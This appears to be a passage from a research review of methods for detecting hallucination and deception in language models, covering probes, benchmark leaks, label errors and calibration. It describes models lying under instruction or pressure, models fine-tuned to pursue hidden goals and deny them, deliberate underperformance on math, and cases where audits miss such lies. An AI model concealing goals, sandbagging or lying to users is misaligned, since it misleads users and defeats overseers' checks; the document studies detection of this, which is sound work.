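In eight of the nine combinations, PEP run at the end of the question, before the model answered, also beat an ordinary linear probe run after the answer. In those cases, the better probe more than made up for not having the answer. These are pooled figures, so they don't show whether either probe could pick the right answer from several.

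Neither method transferred well to new datasets. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, using Google's Gemma 3 12B, PEP's AUROC was 0.625 on trivia, 0.527 on medicine and 0.516 on math. The linear probe's was 0.549, 0.512 and 0.568. This is a harder test than testing on new domains in ParaRel, because the datasets also differ in answer format and in the kinds of mistakes a model makes. The poor transfer fits the idea that probes learn patterns specific to a dataset. A misremembered fact and an arithmetic slip may also affect the activations differently.

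Some benchmarks have a worse problem than predictable questions, because their prompts contain the answers. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which include both a correct answer and a fabricated one in the input. To measure how easily wording alone separates the two, they built a control that compares the answers by word frequency, without access to a language model's activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

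The control has the reference answer, which a detector in real use would not have, so its high scores don't prove that other methods exploit the same differences. Many of those methods score near chance on HaluEval despite the leak. Better evidence is that the AUROC of DRIFT, the pair's own probe, fell from 0.96 to 0.62 on HaluEval when it was rerun on answers that the model wrote freely. The leak may not explain all of that drop, since ChatGPT wrote the original fabrications and they may have been easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

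Results differed sharply between the two datasets with freely written answers. DRIFT and an older probe called SAPLMA both reached 0.91 on HaluBench with Llama-3.3-70B. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stay faithful to supplied documents, they scored 0.47 and 0.46, slightly below chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results include one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. The HaluBench figure also needs some caution, because the word-frequency control scored 0.77 there.

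The method of labeling answers can also make detectors look worse than they are. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, ran four detectors on two small models. AUROCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.89 on trivia, but from 0.46 to 0.59 on TruthfulQA, where a program graded answers by word overlap. The program marked about 60% of answers correct, while published accuracy for models of this size is below 30%, so wrong labels probably explain most of the low scores.

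The same audit reports that the ranking of the four detectors nearly reversed from one model to the other. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because the two models got only 5 and 12 of the 200 trivia questions right, and two random rankings of four detectors would disagree at least this much one time in six.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

Many detectors treat uncertainty as a sign of fabrication. This works when a model is asked for Kalai's birthday and gives a different date each time, but not when it repeats a common misconception every time. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested how much detectors respond to consistency rather than correctness.

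Ganesh and his co-authors varied the prompts for multiple-choice questions in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as reordering the options, and ran the questions on 16 models. Total accuracy hardly changed, even though individual answers did. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, Llama 2 13B Chat stayed close to 35% accuracy across the variations while changing its answer to about 60% of the questions. They call a question consistent for a model if the model gives the same answer under two randomly chosen variations at least 80% of the time.

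They then tested four detectors that measure uncertainty on three benchmarks, comparing average scores for correct and incorrect answers, and for consistent and inconsistent ones. At the 5% significance level, scores differed between consistent and inconsistent answers in eleven of the twelve combinations of detector and benchmark, but between correct and incorrect answers in only six.

None of those six was on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, where most errors are consistent. Errors on Med-HALT are far more often random, and three of the four detectors separated right answers from wrong ones there. Whether a consistency detector can catch fabrication therefore depends partly on the kind of question. The facts that Kalai and colleagues describe favor these detectors, because nothing steers a model toward one particular wrong answer about a fact it has never seen.

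The result applies to uncertainty-based detectors on multiple-choice questions. Ganesh and colleagues didn't test probes trained on labeled errors. Such probes could in principle learn to detect a confident misconception. Their tests also compare averages across models, so they don't show how well a detector ranks individual answers.

Consistency, as they define it, is a property of a question and a model, not of any one answer. It is therefore closer to P(IK) than to P(True), and better for detecting that a model is guessing than for identifying a correct guess. Comparing an answer with the model's other answers can show which answer is most common, but when the model repeats a misconception, that answer is wrong.

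To catch consistent errors, a detector needs evidence from outside the model, such as a document that states the fact. Ganesh and colleagues found that giving models retrieved documents reduced errors overall but turned some consistent errors into inconsistent ones. Rewording a question often changed which documents the search system returned, and this could change the answer.

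## Telling a lie from a situation that invites lying

Lie detectors can also learn the question-side shortcut. Models lie more often when a prompt gives them a reason to, so a detector can score well by recognizing the reason instead of the lie. The training data often creates this shortcut. Ordinary models rarely lie without being told to, so researchers usually collect lies by instructing a model to lie, and every lie then comes with an instruction that the honest replies lack.

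### When the instruction is the label

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built a method on this difference in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They presented a simple factual statement as the model's own reply to two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and one telling it to pretend to be a deceptive person. They trained a linear probe on activations from the reply to predict which instruction preceded it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), who build on the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe stops at something like "The blue whale is the", before the statement becomes true or false.

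The words are the same under both instructions, so the probe has to detect something that the instruction changed inside the model. Ideally this is an intention to deceive, but it could also be a trace of the word "deceptive" or of playing a character. The original probe transferred to some cases where nobody had told the model to lie, with AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading. It also fired on some completely honest replies, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. A model writing a villain's lines has been told to pretend, much like the model in the training data.

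Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the other three factors together explained under 6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. (These shares depend on which instructions the team compared. Its pool included seven control pairs about behavior that isn't deceptive, which would widen the spread if the analysis used them.)

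The team then tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own replies. For each dataset, the table compares the default instructions with the best of the pairs that describe particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

| Dataset | Default instructions | Best-matched instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (prompt tells the model to lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
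| Repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately underperforming | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The default probe was nearly perfect when the test prompts also told the model to lie. When the prompts only pressured the model, the probe did worse than chance, usually scoring honest answers higher than lies. The scores in the right-hand column are higher than we should expect in practice, because the team used the test labels to pick each winning probe. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, averaged 0.721.

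Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations evidently contain enough information to separate the labels, but such a probe can also use any other difference between a dataset's honest and deceptive examples, including differences in their prompts.

### Lies that nobody asked for

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and uninstructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt described a scenario, stated a fact, and asked a question about it. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to answer honestly, to make something up, or to leave something out. In the uninstructed set, the prompt gave no such instruction, but the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive.

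Luikham labeled instructed replies by their instructions and had a language model, GPT-4.1 Mini, judge the uninstructed ones. The table gives AUROCs for linear probes at layer 35.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, response tokens | Instructed, response tokens | 1.000 |
| Uninstructed, response tokens | Instructed, response tokens | 0.999 |
| Uninstructed, response tokens | Uninstructed, response tokens | 0.981 |
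| Instructed, last prompt token | Uninstructed, response tokens | 0.918 |
| Uninstructed, last prompt token | Uninstructed, last prompt token | 0.604 |

The perfect score on instructed deception is very weak evidence that the probe detects lying, because a probe that detected only the instruction would get the same score, even if the model had ignored the instruction.

The uninstructed results are more informative. Every scenario in that set included an incentive, so the presence of an incentive couldn't separate lies from honest replies. Some scenarios could still have produced more lies than others, and the probe at the last prompt token tests whether the prompt alone predicts lying. Its AUROC was 0.604 and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was 53%, where 50% is chance. The probe on response tokens reached an AUROC of 0.981, so most of its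 signal probably came from the reply. This control covers only what a linear probe can detect at one token, but many studies of lie detection lack a comparable control.

The response probe may be detecting whether a reply states the fact given in the prompt, rather than whether the reply is a lie. The judge decided whether each reply was deceptive by comparing it with that fact, which honest replies usually state and deceptive omissions leave out. A text classifier trained on the same prompts and replies would show how much of the 0.981 requires access to the model's activations.

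Luikham also trained probes to classify replies as fabrications, omissions or honest answers. A probe trained on uninstructed replies worked well on instructed deception, correctly classifying 100% of fabrications and 92% of omissions. A probe trained on instructed replies did much worse on uninstructed deception, correctly classifying only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions, although it classified 99.5% of honest answers correctly. A developer who collected lies only by asking for them could therefore end up with a detector that rarely raises a false alarm but misses most of the uninstructed lies it was meant to catch.

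Luikham suggests that uninstructed deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects the obvious ones. Noisier labels might also have kept the probe from relying on details of one setting. A simpler explanation is that the probe couldn't learn to rely on instructions to deceive because its training data contained none.

Luikham took the average difference between deceptive and honest activations in each set and measured the cosine similarity between the two differences. This is 1 for identical directions and about 0.01 by chance here. On response tokens, the similarity was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. At the last prompt token, it was only 0.05 and 0.01. The two kinds of deception have something in common while the model is writing its response, but much less when it has only processed the prompt.

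That token still strongly influences behavior. Luikham took the instructed fabrication direction from the last prompt token and added it to the model's activations as the model answered prompts that didn't ask for fabrication. The judge's average fabrication score rose from 6 to 85 out of 100. Evidently, a direction can make a model lie without being a reliable way to predict whether it is about to lie.

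### The truth and the lie from the same prompt

The most direct way to rule out the prompt as a clue is to compare a lie with a truthful reply to the same prompt. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as *Telling FIBS*, reports such a test. The paper is mainly about a training method in which a lie detector decides whether each of a model's replies goes to an expensive, reliable reviewer or to a cheap one that often prefers lies.

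Each of their prompts contains several ordinary facts and one awkward one. In one, the assistant at a museum knows that a prized Ming vase is probably counterfeit, and the curator asks whether the collection is ready for a gala. The team sampled replies from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters until they had a truthful and a deceptive reply to each prompt. They got most of the deceptive replies by temporarily adding an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response." A judge model then labeled the replies against the prompt without that instruction.

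The detector, a linear probe at the last token of the reply, had a headline AUROC of 0.94 for the 8B model and 0.98 for the 70B model. The team then split the lies by whether the model had been told to deceive. For each group, they computed a paired AUC, the probability that the lie scores higher than the truthful reply to the same prompt. This is a within-prompt AUROC with one pair per prompt.

| Model | Detector's training replies | Paired AUC, uninstructed lies |
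|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Written by the same model | 0.61 |
| Llama 8B | Taken from an existing dataset | 0.54 |
| Llama 70B | Written by the same model | 0.72 |
| Llama 70B | Taken from an existing dataset | 0.53 |

For instructed lies, the paired AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00 in all four settings. At the threshold chosen for actual use, the detector flagged 9% of the 8B model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the 70B model's.

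This didn't show in the headline figures because uninstructed lies were rare in the test set: 271 of 2,979 lies for the 8B model and 122 of 2,928 for the 70B model. Pooled AUROC is an average over all the lies, so a detector that ranked every instructed lie perfectly and did no better than chance on the rest would score 0.95 on the 8B mix and 0.98 on the 70B mix, almost exactly what the team reported.

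Pairing removes the prompt as a clue, but an instruction to deceive can also change how the reply is written. Some deceptive replies in the dataset include stage directions, such as a "nervous smile" or a lowered voice. The 70B model's deceptive replies were also shorter on average than its truthful ones, at 242 tokens against 291. The detector's near-perfect score on instructed lies may partly reflect how models write when asked to act like liars.

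Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues don't take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. Many misled by omission, euphemism or selective framing, and some disclosed the awkward fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply did. In one case, a priest asked a logistics system how safely it had handled his donation shipments. The truthful and deceptive replies both began by praising the system, then admitted that explosives disguised as religious artifacts had passed through undetected. The detector gave both a score of 0.09, which is hard to call a mistake when the replies were so similar.

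### Why the results differ

Luikham's AUROC of 0.981 on uninstructed deception and the AUCs of 0.53 to 0.72 in the paired test come from similar models, Llama 3.1 70B in one study and Llama 3.3 70B in the other, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the gap. The 8B model in the paired test showed the same weakness.

The training data probably matters more. Luikham's best probe was trained on uninstructed deception in the same family of scenarios it was tested on, while the detectors in the paired test were trained mainly on instructed lies or a ready-made dataset. It is fairer to compare those detectors with Luikham's probes trained on instructed deception. The best of these reached 0.918, but it needed an unusual setup in which it was trained at the last prompt token and tested on the response.

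The detectors also used different parts of the reply. Luikham's probe used the response tokens, while the paired test used only the last token of content. An omission or a misleading phrase halfway through a long report may leave little trace at that last token.

Luikham pooled lies and honest replies from different scenarios, which could have inflated the score, but pooling doesn't look like the main cause. The AUROC was 0.604 at the last prompt token, before the reply began, which suggests that the scenario contributed little. Pairing lies with honest replies to the same prompt also leaves out prompts to which the model always lies.

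Errors in the labels could explain part of the gap. A GPT-4o judge agreed with a person on 86% of 50 replies checked, and it labeled 30% of the 8B model's uninstructed replies deceptive. Suppose 20% of uninstructed replies really are deceptive, and the judge mislabels 14% of the deceptive replies and 14% of the honest ones. It would then label about 28% as deceptive, close to the observed 30%, and four in ten of those labels would be wrong. If a perfect detector had to guess on the mislabeled replies, its paired AUC would be about 0.80. Label errors hardly affect the results for instructed lies, because nearly all of those are real lies.

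That calculation suggests bad labels could explain much of the drop from 1.00, but not a fall to 0.53. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, labeled the pairs, so the true error rate may be higher. Luikham's judge had a similar error rate, agreeing with a person on 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings. But Luikham filtered the uninstructed replies, which may have removed borderline cases. Training the same probe on both sets of uninstructed lies, then scoring it within prompts, would distinguish between these explanations.

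### What a label has to establish

Strategic deception depends on the model's aim. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda raise this problem, and it would remain even if a judge always agreed with people. A model that writes a false reply because its prompt asks for one may have no aim beyond following instructions. A model that doesn't mention the vase may be hiding it, or may just have given a short answer about the gala. Labeling replies by the instructions the model was given means assuming the aim is present, and using a judge means inferring it from the text.

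Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of aims by training on knowing falsehoods, mainly contextual ones, which can be identified from the conversation itself. They also include denials of well-known facts, which they call pseudo-contextual because almost any competent model can be assumed to know those facts. Their FIBS dataset has 163,016 transcripts, and a check with a stronger model put the share of wrong labels at 0.74%.

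About three quarters of the transcripts end with a question about an earlier reply, such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a "Yes" or "No" that the researchers wrote. Both answers appear after honest and deceptive replies, so "No" is true after a deceptive reply and false after an honest one. The probe learns to judge this final answer, so it can't predict the label just by recognizing a conversation in which someone lied. In transcripts where models lied under instruction or pressure, the researchers also added replies from other sources so that the probe couldn't use authorship as a clue.

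### The same denial from two models

Reading the conversation is enough to identify contextual falsehoods, but not introspective ones. To test introspective falsehoods, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. One version steers customers who ask about computer chips toward Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out chips. If someone asks that model whether it has a hidden goal of promoting Bird Labs and it says no, it is lying, but a version with a different goal can truthfully give the same answer.

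Without the models' written reasoning, the text has a likelihood ratio of 1, so reading it does not change the odds of a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe, which uses activations from six layers across the last two turns, separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

This comparison uses the same text but different models. The team trained a separate probe on each model's activations, and score scales differ between models, so some of the separation could come from differences between the probes. A second comparison avoids this by using one model and comparing its lies about its own goal with its truthful denials of the other models' goals.

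| Hidden behavior | AUROC | Lies caught at a 2% false positive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 0.997 | 94% |
| Steers users toward animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 37% |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% |
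| Answers math questions wrongly in English | 0.63 | 5% |

The team kept only lies for which the model's reasoning had revealed the goal, so these rates don't cover lies told without that sign. A simpler method, asking "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities the model assigned to "No" and "Yes", did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. The token probabilities therefore reveal many of the lies, even though these models deny their goals in words.

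Training data made some difference here too. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had earlier trained probes on seven of these behaviors using instructed lies about which country a city is in. Their best probe had a median AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.94 for the FIBS probe in a similar test. But much of that gap came from the probe's design, since simple linear probes trained on FIBS reached medians of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer.

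### Subtracting the context

Comparing denials within one model brings back the original problem. All of the Bird Labs model's lies are about Bird Labs and all of its truthful denials are about something else, so a probe could pick out the topic. Hollinsworth and colleagues reduce this risk with a contrast score. They append "Did you respond truthfully?" to the conversation, run the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and subtract:

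contrast = score(context, "Yes") − score(context, "No").

Suppose the probe's score is the sum of an offset that depends only on the context and a term that depends on whether the final answer is a lie. After a lie, "Yes" is another lie and "No" is the truth. After an honest reply, it is the other way around. The offset is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

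| | Offset | Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply, tense situation | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Lie, calm situation | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

In this invented example, a detector that used only the score for "Yes" would rank the honest reply above the lie. The contrast score puts them in the right order.

The subtraction removes only what the context adds equally to both answers. If a topic widens or narrows the gap between "Yes" and "No", that effect remains. Even an equal addition doesn't cancel exactly for the team's two simpler probes, because they convert scores to values between 0 and 1 before subtracting. Raw scores of 1 and 0 become 0.73 and 0.50, a gap of 0.23. If the context adds 3 to both raw scores, they become 0.98 and 0.95, and the gap shrinks to 0.03.

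Zero isn't a natural threshold either. Lies should in principle have positive contrasts, but five of the eight example lies printed in the paper, one for each hidden goal, have negative ones. The probes seem to generally score "Yes" lower than "No", so an operator has to set the threshold using honest examples.

The offset can also contain useful information about the base rate of lying in that kind of situation. The contrast score discards this information, but an operator can add the base rate back as a separate term.

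On politically sensitive questions about China, the contrast score improved every probe on the larger Qwen models. Some of these models' answers repeat official positions that the models appear to know are false. With the follow-up question and the subtraction, all four probe types had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on models with 9 billion or more parameters. This result still needs a within-question check because each model's truthful answers came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions.

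Adding a follow-up question doesn't always help. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues added the same question with only the answer "Yes", so there was nothing to subtract. For Llama models, the question made no difference on prompts with an awkward fact but helped a lot when the detector had to transfer from simple true and false statements. For Qwen models, it lowered AUROC.

A test with multiple-choice exam questions comes closer to holding the situation fixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues first asked a model each question ten times and kept the questions that got the same answer every time. They then added a note that the answer key marked a particular option as correct. When that option was the model's own answer, the model could truthfully say that it would have given the same answer without the key. When it was a different option and the model switched to it, the same claim was a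 lie.

The conversations differed mainly in the option named in the note and the model's arguments for it. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the probe ranked lies above truthful replies almost perfectly. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of honest examples, it caught 53% to 97% of lies across the larger models of all three families tested, with false positive rates of 0% to 7%. A text detector with knowledge of the subject might also do well, since an implausible answer suggests that the model was following the key.

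### One changed line

The Bird Labs model offers a more controlled test because its goal depends on the customer. The system prompt labels each user as "enterprise" or "free". The model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 test questions about chips with enterprise users, and never with free users. It denied having a hidden goal in both cases, so changing one word in the prompt determined whether the denial was a lie (enterprise) or true (free).

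At the threshold in the table, the probe caught 94% of the model's lies to enterprise users and flagged only 2% of its denials about Bird Labs to free users. The probe was therefore not simply flagging every response to a question about the company.

The topic still had some effect. Among free users, denials about Bird Labs tended to score higher than denials about other goals, with an AUROC of 0.745. Both kinds of denial were true, so a probe that responded only to lying should have had an AUROC of about 0.5. The model may have kept some trace of the goal when it wasn't acting on it, or questions about Bird Labs may raise the contrast score for some other reason. An AUROC of 0.90 for another hidden goal could partly reflect a similar effect, but there was no equivalent test for the other seven models.

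More context can also help. For the math model, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an earlier math question that the model had answered wrongly on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without such an example, the model may not believe that it underperforms. But the wrong answer is also evidence in the transcript against the model's denial that it underperforms, so the improvement doesn't show that the probe was detecting the model's beliefs any better.

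The free-user result also shows a limit that no improvement to the probe would remove. Someone auditing the Bird Labs model as a free user would get a true denial and a low probe score, even though the same model misleads enterprise customers.

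## Calibration across kinds of prompt and levels of difficulty

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a detector's probabilities are from the observed frequencies. To compute it, a researcher sorts the responses into score ranges, takes the gap in each range between the average score and the share of bad responses, and averages the gaps, giving ranges with more responses more weight:

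ECE = sum over ranges b of (n_b / N) × |average score in b − share of bad responses in b|.

Here n_b is the number of responses in range b and N is the total. Suppose 100 responses score 0.30 and 20 of them (20%) are bad, while 900 score 0.05 and 54 of them (6%) are bad. The gaps between the score and the actual rate are 10 points and 1 point, so the ECE is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019.

The best classifiers aren't always the best calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models and found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers but gave less reliable probabilities than LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) at 0.0875. The paper also counts wrong verdicts given with over 90% confidence, since an average can hide the errors that matter most to an operator.

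Group calibration requires the probabilities to be right inside each stratum:

P(bad | score = s, group = g) = s, for every score s and group g.

In the earlier example with low-risk and high-risk prompts, 39% of all alarms were correct, but the share was 14% after low-risk prompts and 87% after high-risk ones. A detector that reports a 39% probability of misbehavior for every alarm and 0.8% for every other response has an ECE of zero. Yet the probability it reports for alarms is 25 points too high after low-risk prompts and 48 points too low after high-risk ones, an average error of 33 points. Averaged over all 10,000 responses, the error is only 3.7 points, because 92% of responses set off no alarm. An operator who acts on alarms should therefore check the calibration of flagged responses separately.

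### Why hard prompts get scores that are too low

When a detector is calibrated only on average, each score equals the average risk of all the responses that receive it. If the detector doesn't fully account for the prompt, the same score is too low for responses to riskier prompts and too high for responses to safer ones. In the two-strata example, responses to high-risk prompts have an average score of 11%, but 30% of them are bad. Responses to low-risk prompts have an average score of 3%, but only 1% of them are bad.

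*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives an example involving fabrication. A model is much more likely to be right about the capitals of US states than about citations for theorems in functional analysis. A confidence score that is perfectly calibrated over both kinds of question together could still be too low for every capital and too high for every citation.

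The pattern can reverse if a detector has learned too high a base rate of misbehavior for harmful prompts. Adjusting its scores so that they are right on average could still leave them too high after harmful prompts and too low after innocent-looking ones.

Calibration can vary with language as well as difficulty. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of models' confidence in their own answers across more than 100 languages, found that Llama 3 models were well calibrated only in English. Aya models, built to be multilingual, were overconfident in every language, including English.

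### Ways to define difficulty

Human ratings of difficulty are available before any model answers, and they don't change when the model does. But they don't always match what is difficult for a model. Counting letters, for example, is easy for people but hard for some models.

Task features, such as the number of steps in a problem or turns in a conversation, are easy to compute for a new prompt. They are only rough proxies for difficulty, since a long task can be routine.

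A subject's fame should predict many fabrications about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. It is less useful for predicting arithmetic errors and has no obvious connection with lying.

The model's failure rate over repeated samples is the most direct measure, but it is expensive because someone has to label every sample, and it can change with each new version of the model. Even 30 samples per prompt, the number Kadavath and colleagues used, give only a rough estimate. If the true failure rate is 10%, the observed rate will usually fall between 0% and 20%.

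All four describe how hard a prompt is for the model that answers it, which may differ from how hard the response is for the detector to judge. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) studied AI agents that fill in details the user never gave, such as a date for a flight. They compared the Latent Critic, a small trained add-on that processes the conversation alongside the agent and uses the agent's activations, with a separate language model that judges the text.

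| Difficulty of the task | AUROC, Latent Critic | AUROC, text judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 required parameter | 0.926 | 0.896 |
| 2 required parameters | 0.971 | 0.880 |
| 3 or more | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Shortest conversations (1–3 turns) | 0.959 | 0.897 |
| Medium (3–5 turns) | 0.963 | 0.918 |
| Longest (5–27 turns) | 0.982 | 0.954 |

Both detectors did best on the hardest tasks by either measure. One possible reason is that a tool call with many parameters gives the agent more chances to invent something, and detecting one invention is enough to flag the call. The test set had only about 300 calls, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

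AUROC within a stratum doesn't measure whether the probabilities in that stratum are accurate. When Vijayvargiya and Lokesh split the calls by length, 45% of the shortest quarter and 70% of the longest quarter were bad, yet the Latent Critic's AUROC was nearly the same for both (0.966 and 0.955). A detector that converted scores to probabilities the same way at every length would probably understate the risk of long calls.

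### Circular strata

A researcher who sorts prompts by failure rate should test calibration on new samples. Suppose every prompt has exactly a 10% chance of a bad response, and a detector correctly reports 10% each time. The researcher samples ten responses per prompt and calls a prompt "hard" if at least two are bad. By chance, about 26% of the prompts end up in the hard group. In these samples, 23% of responses to "hard" prompts are bad, compared with 5% for "easy" ones. The detector seems to understate risk on hard prompts and overstate it on easy ones, even though the prompts don't differ. If the researcher draws new samples, both rates return to about 10%.

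Building strata from the detector's own score causes a milder problem. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests rules that decide when a model should answer, using a threshold on an uncertainty score to keep the error rate under a limit. When the mix of questions shifted toward hard ones, a single threshold for all questions broke the limit in 47% of trials. But the test defined hard questions as those with a high uncertainty score, so the shift was certain to make the limit harder to keep. When a different model's score defined difficulty, the single threshold still broke the limit in 31% to 39% of trials, which suggests that the circular definition had exaggerated a real failure.

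### How many labels each stratum needs

Splitting the data by kind of prompt and difficulty soon leaves too few bad responses in each stratum to measure calibration. If 2 of 200 responses in a stratum are bad, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3% to 3.6%. Detector estimates of 0.5% and 3% are both consistent with the data, although the second is six times the first. Narrowing the interval to about half a percentage point on either side of 1% takes around 1,500 labeled responses in that stratum.

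That is enough only for the stratum's overall rate. Group calibration also requires the right rate in each score range. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri et al., 2024) derives how many labels are needed to guarantee, with high probability, that every range in every group is accurate to within 10 percentage points. With 1,000 labels in total, each range needs about 300. With 20,000, each needs about 500, because more ranges could go wrong. Twenty topics with five score ranges each would therefore take about 50,000 labels. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer labels may be enough in practice. However, an error of 10 points is far too large when only 1% of responses are bad.

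Small samples make calibration look worse than it is. Even a calibrated detector's predicted probabilities will differ from the observed rates by chance, and these differences don't cancel out because ECE uses their absolute values. When many groups are compared, the largest error is especially likely to come from a small group whose sample was unrepresentative by chance.

### Multicalibration step by step

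Real prompts belong to several groups at once. A question can be about medicine, need advanced knowledge and be ambiguous. Multicalibration asks for calibration in each of many overlapping groups, though not necessarily in every intersection of them. Detommaso and colleagues apply it to fabrication, correcting the scores of an existing detector without changing the language model:

1. Start with any confidence score. Their main experiments use P(True), a model's own estimate that an answer is correct.
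2. Form groups. One way is to turn each prompt into an embedding and cluster similar ones. Another is to have a language model answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the prompt is ambiguous or requires at least high-school knowledge.
3. For every combination of a group and a score range, use labeled examples to find the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers. Square the gap and multiply it by the share of all examples in that combination. Choose the combination with the largest result.
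4. Correct the scores in it. If math answers that score 0.8 are right only 60% of the time, lower those scores to 0.6.
5. Go back to step 3. The groups overlap, so lowering the math scores may have upset the calibration of another group that includes some of the same questions.
6. Stop when the squared error on a separate validation set no longer falls, or when the next correction would rest on too few examples.

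If the true frequencies were known, each correction would reduce the squared error, and the process would end after a limited number of rounds. But gaps measured on real data are partly noise in small combinations, so later corrections can make the scores worse on new prompts. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this overfitting by stopping early, using wider score ranges, such as everything above 0.7, and rescaling the scores in a range with a smooth curve instead of shifting them all by the same amount.

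They tested the methods on 16 subject areas from MMLU, a set of exam questions. Multicalibration had been fitted to groups that came from yes-or-no questions, so the subject areas did not exactly match those groups. The table gives the average squared gap between score and accuracy, where 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. The first column is the simple average over the 16 areas.

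| Correction | All 16 areas | Law | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.091 | 0.126 | 0.089 |
| Binning, without groups | 0.032 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| Smooth rescaling, without groups | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.068 |
| Basic multicalibration | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.081 |
| Multicalibration with measures against overfitting | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.064 |

Most of the improvement came from rescaling the scores without using groups. Using groups helped a little more, but only with the measures against overfitting. Basic multicalibration did worse on average than either method that ignored groups. Even the best method left a typical gap of about 15 points.

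Detommaso and colleagues also warn that the guarantees cover prompts like those in the calibration data but not prompts written by attackers. An attacker could try to word a request so that it falls into a group with a low recorded risk.

### QA-calibration and long texts

Manggala and colleagues' method, QA-calibration, sorts question-answer pairs into groups that don't overlap. It computes an embedding of each pair, repeatedly splits the embedding space into cells, and fits a separate correction in each cell. One version first fits a logistic regression with a separate intercept and slope for each cell, keeping the estimates for cells with little data close to the overall pattern.

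In a test on MMLU, Mistral, an open model, stated its confidence in words or numbers. With numerical confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy within cells was 64 points before correction. Ordinary logistic rescaling reduced it to 26 points, and the version that shares data between cells reduced it to 15. This comparison favors the new method, which was fitted to the same cells used to measure the error, while ordinary rescaling ignored them. Another language model judged which answers were correct, so some labels may be wrong. The corrected scores were also more useful for deciding which answers to show. Accuracy averaged over possible confidence cutoffs rose from 0.255 to 0.306.

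A long answer can contain both true and false claims, so Liu and Wu (2024) calibrate each claim separately in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*. They had two small models write biographies of 8,541 people and sorted the people into 77 overlapping groups by attributes such as sex and by combinations of two attributes.

Their most successful method is a single logistic regression with one term for the detector's score and one for each group:

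P(claim is correct) = σ(λ₀ + λ₁ × score + sum of λ_g over the groups that the person belongs to).

When Llama 2's claims were scored by how consistently it repeated them, ordinary rescaling had a squared calibration error of 0.00022 over all claims and 0.058 in the worst group. Liu and Wu describe the second error as 263 times the first. Taking square roots gives typical gaps of about 1.5 and 24 percentage points, a ratio of 16. Adding the group terms reduced the worst group's squared error to 0.006, a typical gap of about 8 points.

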